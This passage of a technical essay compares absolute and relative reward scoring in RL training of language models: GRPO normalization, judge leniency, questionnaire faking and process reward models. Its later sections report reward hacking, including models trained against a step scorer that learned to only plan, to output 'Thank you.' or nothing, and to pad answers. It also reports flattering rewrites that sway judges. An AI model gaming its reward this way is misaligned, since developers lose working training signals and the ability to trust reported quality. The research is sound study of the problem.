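Relative scores can also help when a reliable test has already separated the successes from the failures. In *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) train agents that fix software bugs. An automatic test gives each attempt a 1 if it passes and a 0 if it fails. The model being trained then compares pairs of failed attempts at the same task and uses a correct fix as a reference to judge which made more useful progress. The method turns these comparisons into scores, standardizes them within the group of failures and limits them to between −0.15 and 0.15, so every failed attempt still receives much less than the reward of 1 for passing.

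On a standard set of software problems, accuracy rose from 32.1% to 34.7% for Qwen3-14B and from 34.4% to 35.5% for Qwen3-32B. Random scores of the same size didn't reproduce the gains. The reported variation covers repeated evaluations but not repeated training runs, so the smaller gain in particular could be due to chance.

The limit of 0.15 offers little protection when every attempt fails. Suppose four failures have rewards of 0.15, 0, 0 and −0.15. If GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the best failure gets an advantage of 1.41, and it would get the same advantage if a limit of 0.01 shrank all the rewards in proportion. Subtracting the mean of the other three rewards, without the division, gives it an advantage of only 0.20. Either way, training reinforces a failed attempt. Wu and colleagues want this because the model would otherwise learn nothing from such a group, but it makes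 training depend heavily on the model's judgment of its own failures.

### Removing the level of a prompt

GRPO subtracts the average reward of the responses to each prompt, so rewards of 0.8 and 0.9 on one prompt give the same advantages as 0.1 and 0.2 on another. Scoring segments relative to others in the same response likewise removes differences in overall level between responses.

In ordinary training, losing the ability to compare scores across prompts is mostly harmless. A model doesn't choose its prompts, so it can't increase its reward by switching from hard ones to easy ones. Subtracting the group's average makes the expected update slightly smaller but doesn't change its direction.

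The argument that training needs the absolute level of reward comes from groups in which every response is poor. Suppose negative rewards indicate wrong answers and a group has rewards of −2, −2, −2 and −1. With the group average of −1.75 as the baseline, the last answer gets an advantage of +0.75 despite being wrong. Garg, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *CoRPO*, prevent this by never letting the baseline fall below a fixed threshold for correctness. With a threshold of 0, the four advantages are −2, −2, −2 and −1. They trained Qwen3-8B to judge solutions and found that a judge trained on code did better on mathematics with this change than with GRPO, as did a judge trained on mathematics and tested on code.

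The sign of the advantage matters less than this example suggests. If a prompt's average reward is always below the threshold, the new baseline is a constant, and a constant baseline doesn't change the direction of the expected update. Training still favors the −1 answer because it penalizes the others more. The benefit must come from something else, such as less noise, a different update size, or prompts on which the average is sometimes above the threshold. Garg and colleagues cite research suggesting that baselines mainly control how aggressive the updates are.

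Side rewards, such as a bonus for brevity, are a clearer danger. *EFRame* (2025) describes groups in which every answer is wrong and the rewards differ only because of answer length. The shortest wrong answer then gets a positive advantage, and dividing by the standard deviation makes a tiny bonus for brevity count as much as a large one.

When rewards only mark answers right or wrong, centering on the group's average means that a group whose responses all have the same reward has no effect on training. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) found that 69% of 800 four-response groups from one training run were like this. With groups of four, centering scored 28.4% on a set of school mathematics problems, while measuring the advantage from a fixed reference point scored 73.8%. With groups of eight, the scores were 81.7% and 85.8%, so most of the damage came from using very small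 groups.

### Dividing by the group's spread

Dividing by the standard deviation causes a separate problem, because the group's success rate then determines the size of the advantages. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) gives the size for a correct answer as

√(number wrong / number correct)

A correct answer gets 2.65 if it is the only one out of eight, but 0.38 if seven of the eight are correct. The only correct answer therefore gets seven times as much credit, even if it was a lucky guess.

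The effect is worse when the outcome itself involves chance, as in forecasting. Suppose an event has an 80% chance of happening, and a model gives one forecast of 80% and another of 100%. The reward is minus the squared error.

| Outcome | Reward for 80% | Reward for 100% | Advantages after centering and division |
|---|---|---|---|
| It happens | −0.04 | 0 | −1 and +1 |
| It doesn't happen | −0.64 | −1 | +1 and −1 |
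| Average | −0.16 | −0.20 | −0.6 and +0.6 |

The honest forecast has the better average reward, but training pushes the model toward the overconfident one. Being certain and wrong loses nine times as much reward as being certain and right gains, and dividing by the standard deviation removes this difference. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) found this overconfidence in GRPO and found that leaving out the division produced calibrated forecasts. *AlphaBet* (2026), which describes a forecasting agent, keeps the centering but leaves out the division for the same reason. It adds that the division can make forecasts too cautious or shift probability between outcomes. A critic trained with the division could lose the calibration that makes absolute scores useful.

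Rewards can also be ipsative before GRPO centers them. If each response's reward is the share of the other responses it beats, the total is the same for every group, so the average reward stays flat however much the model improves. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) shows that GRPO still trains on such rewards, and amplifies them by K/(K − 1) for groups of K responses, even though they can't change the objective. A reward shared by the whole group, such as credit to every response when at least one succeeds, has no effect because centering removes it.

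### Choosing training data across prompts

Training a reward model on pairs of responses leaves a constant in its scores undetermined, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that this constant can differ from prompt to prompt. The training data therefore don't determine whether a response that scores 3 on one prompt is better than a response that scores 2 on another.

Scores must be comparable between responses to different prompts when developers use them to filter data. Suppose the two responses to one prompt deserve ratings of 3.5 and 3.0, and the two responses to another deserve 1.5 and 1.0. If developers keep the two highest-rated responses, the average rating is 3.25. If they first subtract each prompt's average, they keep the better response to each prompt instead, and the average original rating falls to 2.5.

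Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, measured this effect with six reward models and 378 prompts, each with four responses that people had rated for helpfulness from 0 to 4. They kept the highest-scoring 30% of all responses. When they selected by raw score, the average rating was 3.20 to 3.33, compared with 2.83 for a random selection. Subtracting each prompt's average score, estimated from 12 separate responses, didn't change the order within any prompt, but the average rating of the selection fell by 0.07 to 0.33. With Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 as judges, it fell by 0.10 and 0.22.

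The three reward models trained on pairs lost 0.15 to 0.33, so their raw scores contained useful information about prompts, even though pairwise training doesn't constrain the level of the scores.

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also trained small reward models with and without a target for each prompt's average rating. At 1.7 billion parameters, the model without the target was slightly better at choosing between responses to the same prompt (76.1% accuracy against 75.3%), but the responses it selected across prompts had an average rating 0.12 lower. The model that was worse for filtering data would therefore have scored higher on a benchmark that only compares responses to the same prompt.

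The ratings of the selected responses don't measure how well a model trained on them performs. Raw scores favor prompts that already have good responses. Subtracting the averages moved some of the selection to prompts with poor responses, which a developer might prefer if those prompts cover skills the model lacks.

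## Whether lost levels or biased levels do more harm

The prompt averages that Modrzejewski and Radzikowski subtracted contained real information about quality, but an average can also contain bias. If a judge model is lenient toward a response, all of that response's scores are too high, and normalization removes the leniency along with the true level. Whether this helps or hurts depends partly on whether the leniency or the true level varies more.

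### What centering removes

Suppose a scorer gives step i of a response the score

sᵢ = m + b + qᵢ + dᵢ

Here m is the true average quality of the response's steps, and b is the scorer's bias toward the response as a whole, both measured from their averages across responses. qᵢ is how much better step i is than the response's average step, and dᵢ is the scorer's extra bias toward step i, so both average zero within the response. Subtracting the response's mean score leaves qᵢ + dᵢ, so centering removes general leniency but not a bias toward one kind of step.

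Comparing responses requires an estimate of each one's true level, m. The raw average gives m + b, so it is off by the bias b. Centering treats all responses as equally good, so it is off by m. If m has a standard deviation of 0.3 and b has one of 0.1, the typical error is 0.1 with raw averages and 0.3 with centering. Swapping the two standard deviations swaps the errors.

Partial centering does better than either. If the bias is unrelated to quality, the best estimate of m is the raw average multiplied by

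Var(m) / [Var(m) + Var(b)]

This factor is 0.9 in the first case and 0.1 in the second, and the typical error is 0.095 in both. In principle, then, discarding the level completely is the best way to compare a fixed set of responses only if the level contains no information. This argument does not hold if a model can learn to increase the bias.

### Faking on questionnaires

Comparisons help most when one general impression affects every rating. Brown and Maydeu-Olivares describe a study by Bartram in which managers assessed their employees' behavior. When the managers compared statements instead of rating each one, correlations with related traits rose by as much as 50%.

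Job applicants have a reason to bias their answers. In *Does Forcing Reduce Faking?*, Cao and Drasgow (2019) combined studies that compared forced-choice personality scores from low-stakes settings with those from high-stakes settings such as hiring. Higher stakes raised scores by an average of only 0.06 standard deviations, compared with about 0.3 to 0.7 in earlier meta-analyses of ordinary ratings. Forced choice was most resistant to faking when the statements were equally desirable and the scores were normative.

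The 0.06 figure may be too low. Critics point out that more than 120,000 of the people came from one study, in which the low-stakes group may have thought their answers counted. If both groups were faking, the difference between them would be small in any format.

Traits that mattered for the job also rose more than other traits. The algebra predicts this, because exaggerating everything adds to b, while exaggerating one useful trait adds to dᵢ. *Examining the fakability of forced-choice individual differences measures* (Cao, 2016) tested targeted faking of career interests with 1,559 people. Forced choice reduced exaggeration of interests unrelated to the target job but not of interests that matched it, and faking still made the scores worse predictors. If all applicants exaggerated equally, their ranking wouldn't change, so the damage comes from differences in how much people fake. A small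 average shift is therefore weak evidence that a test ranks applicants fairly.

*It's All Relative* linked ipsativity to weaker construct validity but smaller shifts in average scores from faking. It also found that tests were more ipsative when the statements in each block were equally desirable, and when the tests were scored by adding up points rather than with an item response model such as Thurstone's. But the model removed ipsativity fully only if some blocks mixed more and less desirable statements, and such blocks are easier to fake.

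Both meta-analyses found that equally desirable statements reduce faking, but they seem to disagree about scoring. Cao and Drasgow found that normative scoring increased resistance to faking, while *It's All Relative* found that more normative tests may be easier to fake. It is unclear whether recovering the level makes a test easier to fake, or whether only unbalanced blocks do.

### Language models trying to impress

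Okada and colleagues invented people for nine language models to play, so they knew each person's intended traits and could measure both kinds of error. The models either rated 60 statements about five broad personality traits on a seven-point scale, or saw the same statements in 30 pairs and used a seven-point scale to mark which one fit better. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had rated each statement's desirability from 1 to 9, and the two statements in a pair never differed by more than 0.18.

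With ratings, telling the nine models to make a good impression moved all five traits in the desirable direction for every model. All 45 shifts were statistically significant, compared with 4 of 45 for the pairs. The traits moved together, so most of the bias was probably the general kind that comparisons cancel.

The pairs usually recovered the intended traits less accurately, although most correlations with them stayed above 0.5. Some of this loss may come from having only 30 comparisons instead of 60 ratings, rather than from the missing level. Fewer answers also make scores noisier and real shifts harder to detect, so the drop from 45 to 4 probably overstates the benefit. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were among the nine models tested, so the pairs may have been unusually well matched for them.

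### Lenient judges

Leniency is easy to correct if it is the same for every response. Huang and Zhou (2026), in *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment*, had GPT-4o mini judge 232 papers submitted to a machine learning conference from their titles and abstracts. It rated each paper from 1 to 10 and also compared papers in pairs, and the researchers converted the comparisons to Elo ratings, the system used in chess. The direct ratings averaged 2.13 points higher than the human reviewers' scores. Of the papers that reviewers had scored below 6, only 4.3% were rejected when a cutoff of 6 was applied to the direct ratings, compared with 66.4% using the Elo ratings. But the two methods ordered the papers about equally well, with rank correlations of 0.42 and 0.41 with the reviewers' scores.

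Huang and Zhou then judged all 11,513 scored submissions and moved each method's cutoff so that it rejected the same share of papers as the reviewers' scores did. Agreement with the reviewers, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, rose from 0.004 to 0.112 for direct ratings, compared with 0.079 for Elo. Direct rating took about a quarter as many calls to the model. Both methods agreed only weakly with the reviewers, and a real conference would have to estimate the right rejection rate. Still, the main advantage of comparisons in this test was a better-placed scale, which moving the cutoff for direct ratings achieved with fewer calls to the model.

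A single correction isn't enough if a scorer's leniency varies, for example by language. Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026), in *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, gave model judges and reward models the same questions and answers in 23 languages. The judges' average scores differed between languages by 0.4 to 0.5 points on a five-point scale, and languages with less text on the web tended to get higher scores. With the same cutoff for every language, one reward model accepted 23% of responses in English and 67% in Ukrainian. Yet when it compared two responses in the same language, it picked the better one 93% of the time in English and 87% in Ukrainian.

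Comparing responses in the same language cancels this leniency, but comparing an English response with a Hindi one doesn't. Zhou and colleagues warn that a model in training could earn higher rewards by switching languages. If the leniency raises every step score by the same amount, centering the scores within each response would remove that incentive, but it would also remove from the scores any real difference in overall quality between the responses.

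### When comparisons help and when they mislead

Separate scores can also be too coarse to show which response is better. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) asked GPT-5 to score responses from 0 to 100, but GPT-5 used only about 20 different values. In a test of 7,000 pairs of responses, 59.8% tied. Choosing by score gave 21.1% of the improvement a perfect judge would give over random choice, while asking GPT-5 to compare the two responses directly gave 61.2%. When the scores tied but the reference labels didn't, the direct comparisons were right 78.5% of the time. The 7,000 pairs included 500 easy ones that raised the overall results, and direct comparisons helped less reliably when there were four responses to choose from.

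Comparisons can also produce a winner when two answers hardly differ. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, asked two OpenAI models to judge pairs of strong answers to 29 tasks, repeating each judgment 50 times. The answers' average scores differed by 0.19 points out of 10 with one judge and 0.36 with the other. The judges still usually chose a winner, and on average 13.6% of a judge's verdicts on a pair disagreed with its most common verdict. A training method that treats every verdict as a clear preference would therefore learn from some differences that are mostly noise.

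A bias that favors only one of the responses can affect a direct comparison more than separate scores. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) took answers that a judge had ranked lower and rewrote them to sound more assertive, more elaborate or more flattering without changing the facts. This reversed the judge's preference in about 35% of direct comparisons but 9% of cases with separate scores. When two responses followed all of their instructions equally well, separate scores tied 85% to 93% of the time, while direct comparisons tied at most 7.3% of the time. Separate scores may be more stable partly because they are coarse, and a score that doesn't change with tone may also not change with a small improvement in content.

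*The Comparative Trap* (Jeong, Park and colleagues, 2024) found that whether relative or absolute scoring works better depends on the responses. It tested judges on ordinary answers and on pairs in which the worse answer looked impressive but didn't follow the instructions. The table shows how often the judges agreed with people, in percent.

| Judge | Ordinary answers, separate scores | Ordinary answers, comparison | Misleading answers, separate scores | Misleading answers, comparison |
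|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 51.55 | 60.65 | 52.35 | 36.05 |
| GPT-4 | 54.64 | 67.90 | 82.76 | 77.74 |
| GPT-4o mini | 61.72 | 67.20 | 78.05 | 68.03 |
| GPT-4o | 52.29 | 69.41 | 87.77 | 85.89 |

With all four judges, comparisons did better than absolute scoring on ordinary answers and worse on misleading ones. The disadvantage on misleading answers was only 1.9 points for GPT-4o, so it may be small or absent in current models, which are much more capable. In 64 of 100 wrong verdicts that Jeong and colleagues checked by hand, the judge had correctly described the worse answer's weaknesses before choosing it.

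Having judges analyze two answers separately before comparing them raised GPT-4o mini's accuracy on misleading answers from 68.03% to 78.06% but lowered it on ordinary ones from 67.20% to 64.10%. But separate scoring doesn't always protect against manipulation. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) cites research in which adversarial responses fooled judges more easily when they scored answers separately than when they compared them.

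### Gaming step scores in training

Unlike a fixed set of responses, a model in training can exploit a scorer's biases. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trained a process reward model on human judgments of reasoning steps and used it to train three Qwen models on mathematics. The usual method credits each step with the sum of its own reward and all later rewards. In one wrong solution, the first three steps only planned the work, and the other six attempted it. The planning steps got credits of 2.54, 1.57 and 0.82, while the other six all got negative credit. This training taught the model to plan without solving anything. Training collapsed at its 25th step, and by the 80th, average accuracy had fallen to about 30%, from 39.5% before training.

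Centering the scores within the response wouldn't have prevented this, because the PRM's bias toward the planning steps is part of dᵢ. Judging from the credits, the nine step scores averaged 0.28 and the planning steps scored between 0.75 and 0.99, so the planning steps would still have been above average.

Cheng and colleagues' method, PURE, makes a response worth roughly as much as its worst step. It replaces each step score rᵢ with

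r*ᵢ = rᵢ · exp(−rᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(−rⱼ/T)

The exponential terms form a softmax of the negative scores, so the worst step gets the largest weight. PURE's weights depend only on how the step scores within a response compare with each other, but they multiply absolute scores. Adding a constant to every score therefore doesn't change the weights, but it raises the response's total reward by that constant.

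In the earlier example, response A's steps scored 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and response B's scored 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. At a temperature of 0.1, which Cheng and colleagues used in training, the weights for both responses are 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67. The weighted rewards add up to 0.74 for A and 0.14 for B, which preserves the gap of 0.6. A plain sum also preserves the level, but it rewards length. Three steps that each score 0.9 add up to 2.7, and ten add up to 9. PURE gives both responses 0.9. In the wrong solution with three planning steps, PURE's formula gave every step negative credit.

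PURE delayed the gaming but didn't end it. When the PRM supplied the only reward, PRM scores kept rising at step 270 while accuracy fell sharply. The model had learned to write irrelevant responses such as "Thank you.", or nothing at all. The PRM processes text from left to right, so it couldn't detect that no solution would follow and gave these responses high scores. Mean-one weights with a reliable outcome reward would avoid this problem, because a wrong answer would still get a low reward.

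Adding answer checks for about 800 of the 8,000 training problems kept training stable. Qwen2.5-Math-7B then averaged 53.3% on five tests, compared with 49.3% for the process reward model (PRM) alone and 48.3% for answer checks on every problem. But nearly all of the improvement over the PRM alone came from one test, and the difference on the other four averaged only 0.6 points. The scores also come from the best saved version of each model, so they don't reflect the damage from reward gaming later in training. The stable training is therefore stronger evidence for adding answer checks than the test scores are.

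Outcome rewards can fail too. In a run that combined answer checks with doubled PRM rewards, the model began writing long, repetitive responses that the checker still marked correct, and training collapsed within five updates.

### Which error matters more

Losing the level does more harm than a bias that is the same in every response, because a new cutoff can correct the bias but nothing can recover the level from normalized scores alone. Process reward models (PRMs) that overestimate success most on hard problems need a correction that varies with the problem, but their scores still preserve more information than scores with the level removed.

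If the bias varies and nothing is exploiting it, whether losing the level does more harm than keeping a biased one depends on how well the level tracks quality. In Landesberg's main test, with 5,000 prompts and four responses to each, GPT-5's scores correlated with the reference labels at 0.47 overall and 0.27 within prompts. These figures, and the share of variation that came from differences between prompts, imply a correlation of about 0.53 between the prompts' average scores and their average labels, so the level was the more accurate part of the scores. It is unknown whether the same holds for the average step scores of individual responses.

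In training, biased levels usually do more harm than lost levels because the model can learn to increase the bias. Discarding the level of the step scores is fairly safe when there is a reliable outcome reward. Without one, normalization removes the incentive to inflate every score, but the model can still gain by writing more of the steps that the scorer overrates.

The least clear case is training with a fairly accurate PRM and only a few checked answers. An experiment could keep different amounts of the level by giving each step the credit

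(sᵢ − s̄) + k(s̄ − S)

Here s̄ is the response's mean step score and S is the mean of s̄ over all responses to the same prompt. Setting k to 0 centers the scores fully, while setting it to 1 keeps all of the difference between responses. Dividing by the number of steps would prevent longer responses from getting more total credit. Researchers could train models with k at 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 1, and with answer checks on none, 10% or all of the problems, repeating each run several times. Before training, they could estimate Var(m) and Var(b) by comparing PRM scores with human labels. During training, they would track whether PRM scores and accuracy on new problems still rose together.

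If training with k = 1 gave the best results throughout, losing the level would be the bigger problem. If it gave faster learning at first but worse results later, bias would be the bigger problem in long runs, and developers could try lowering k during training. If even k = 0 led to gaming, the cause would be the PRM's bias toward particular steps, which no choice of k would fix.
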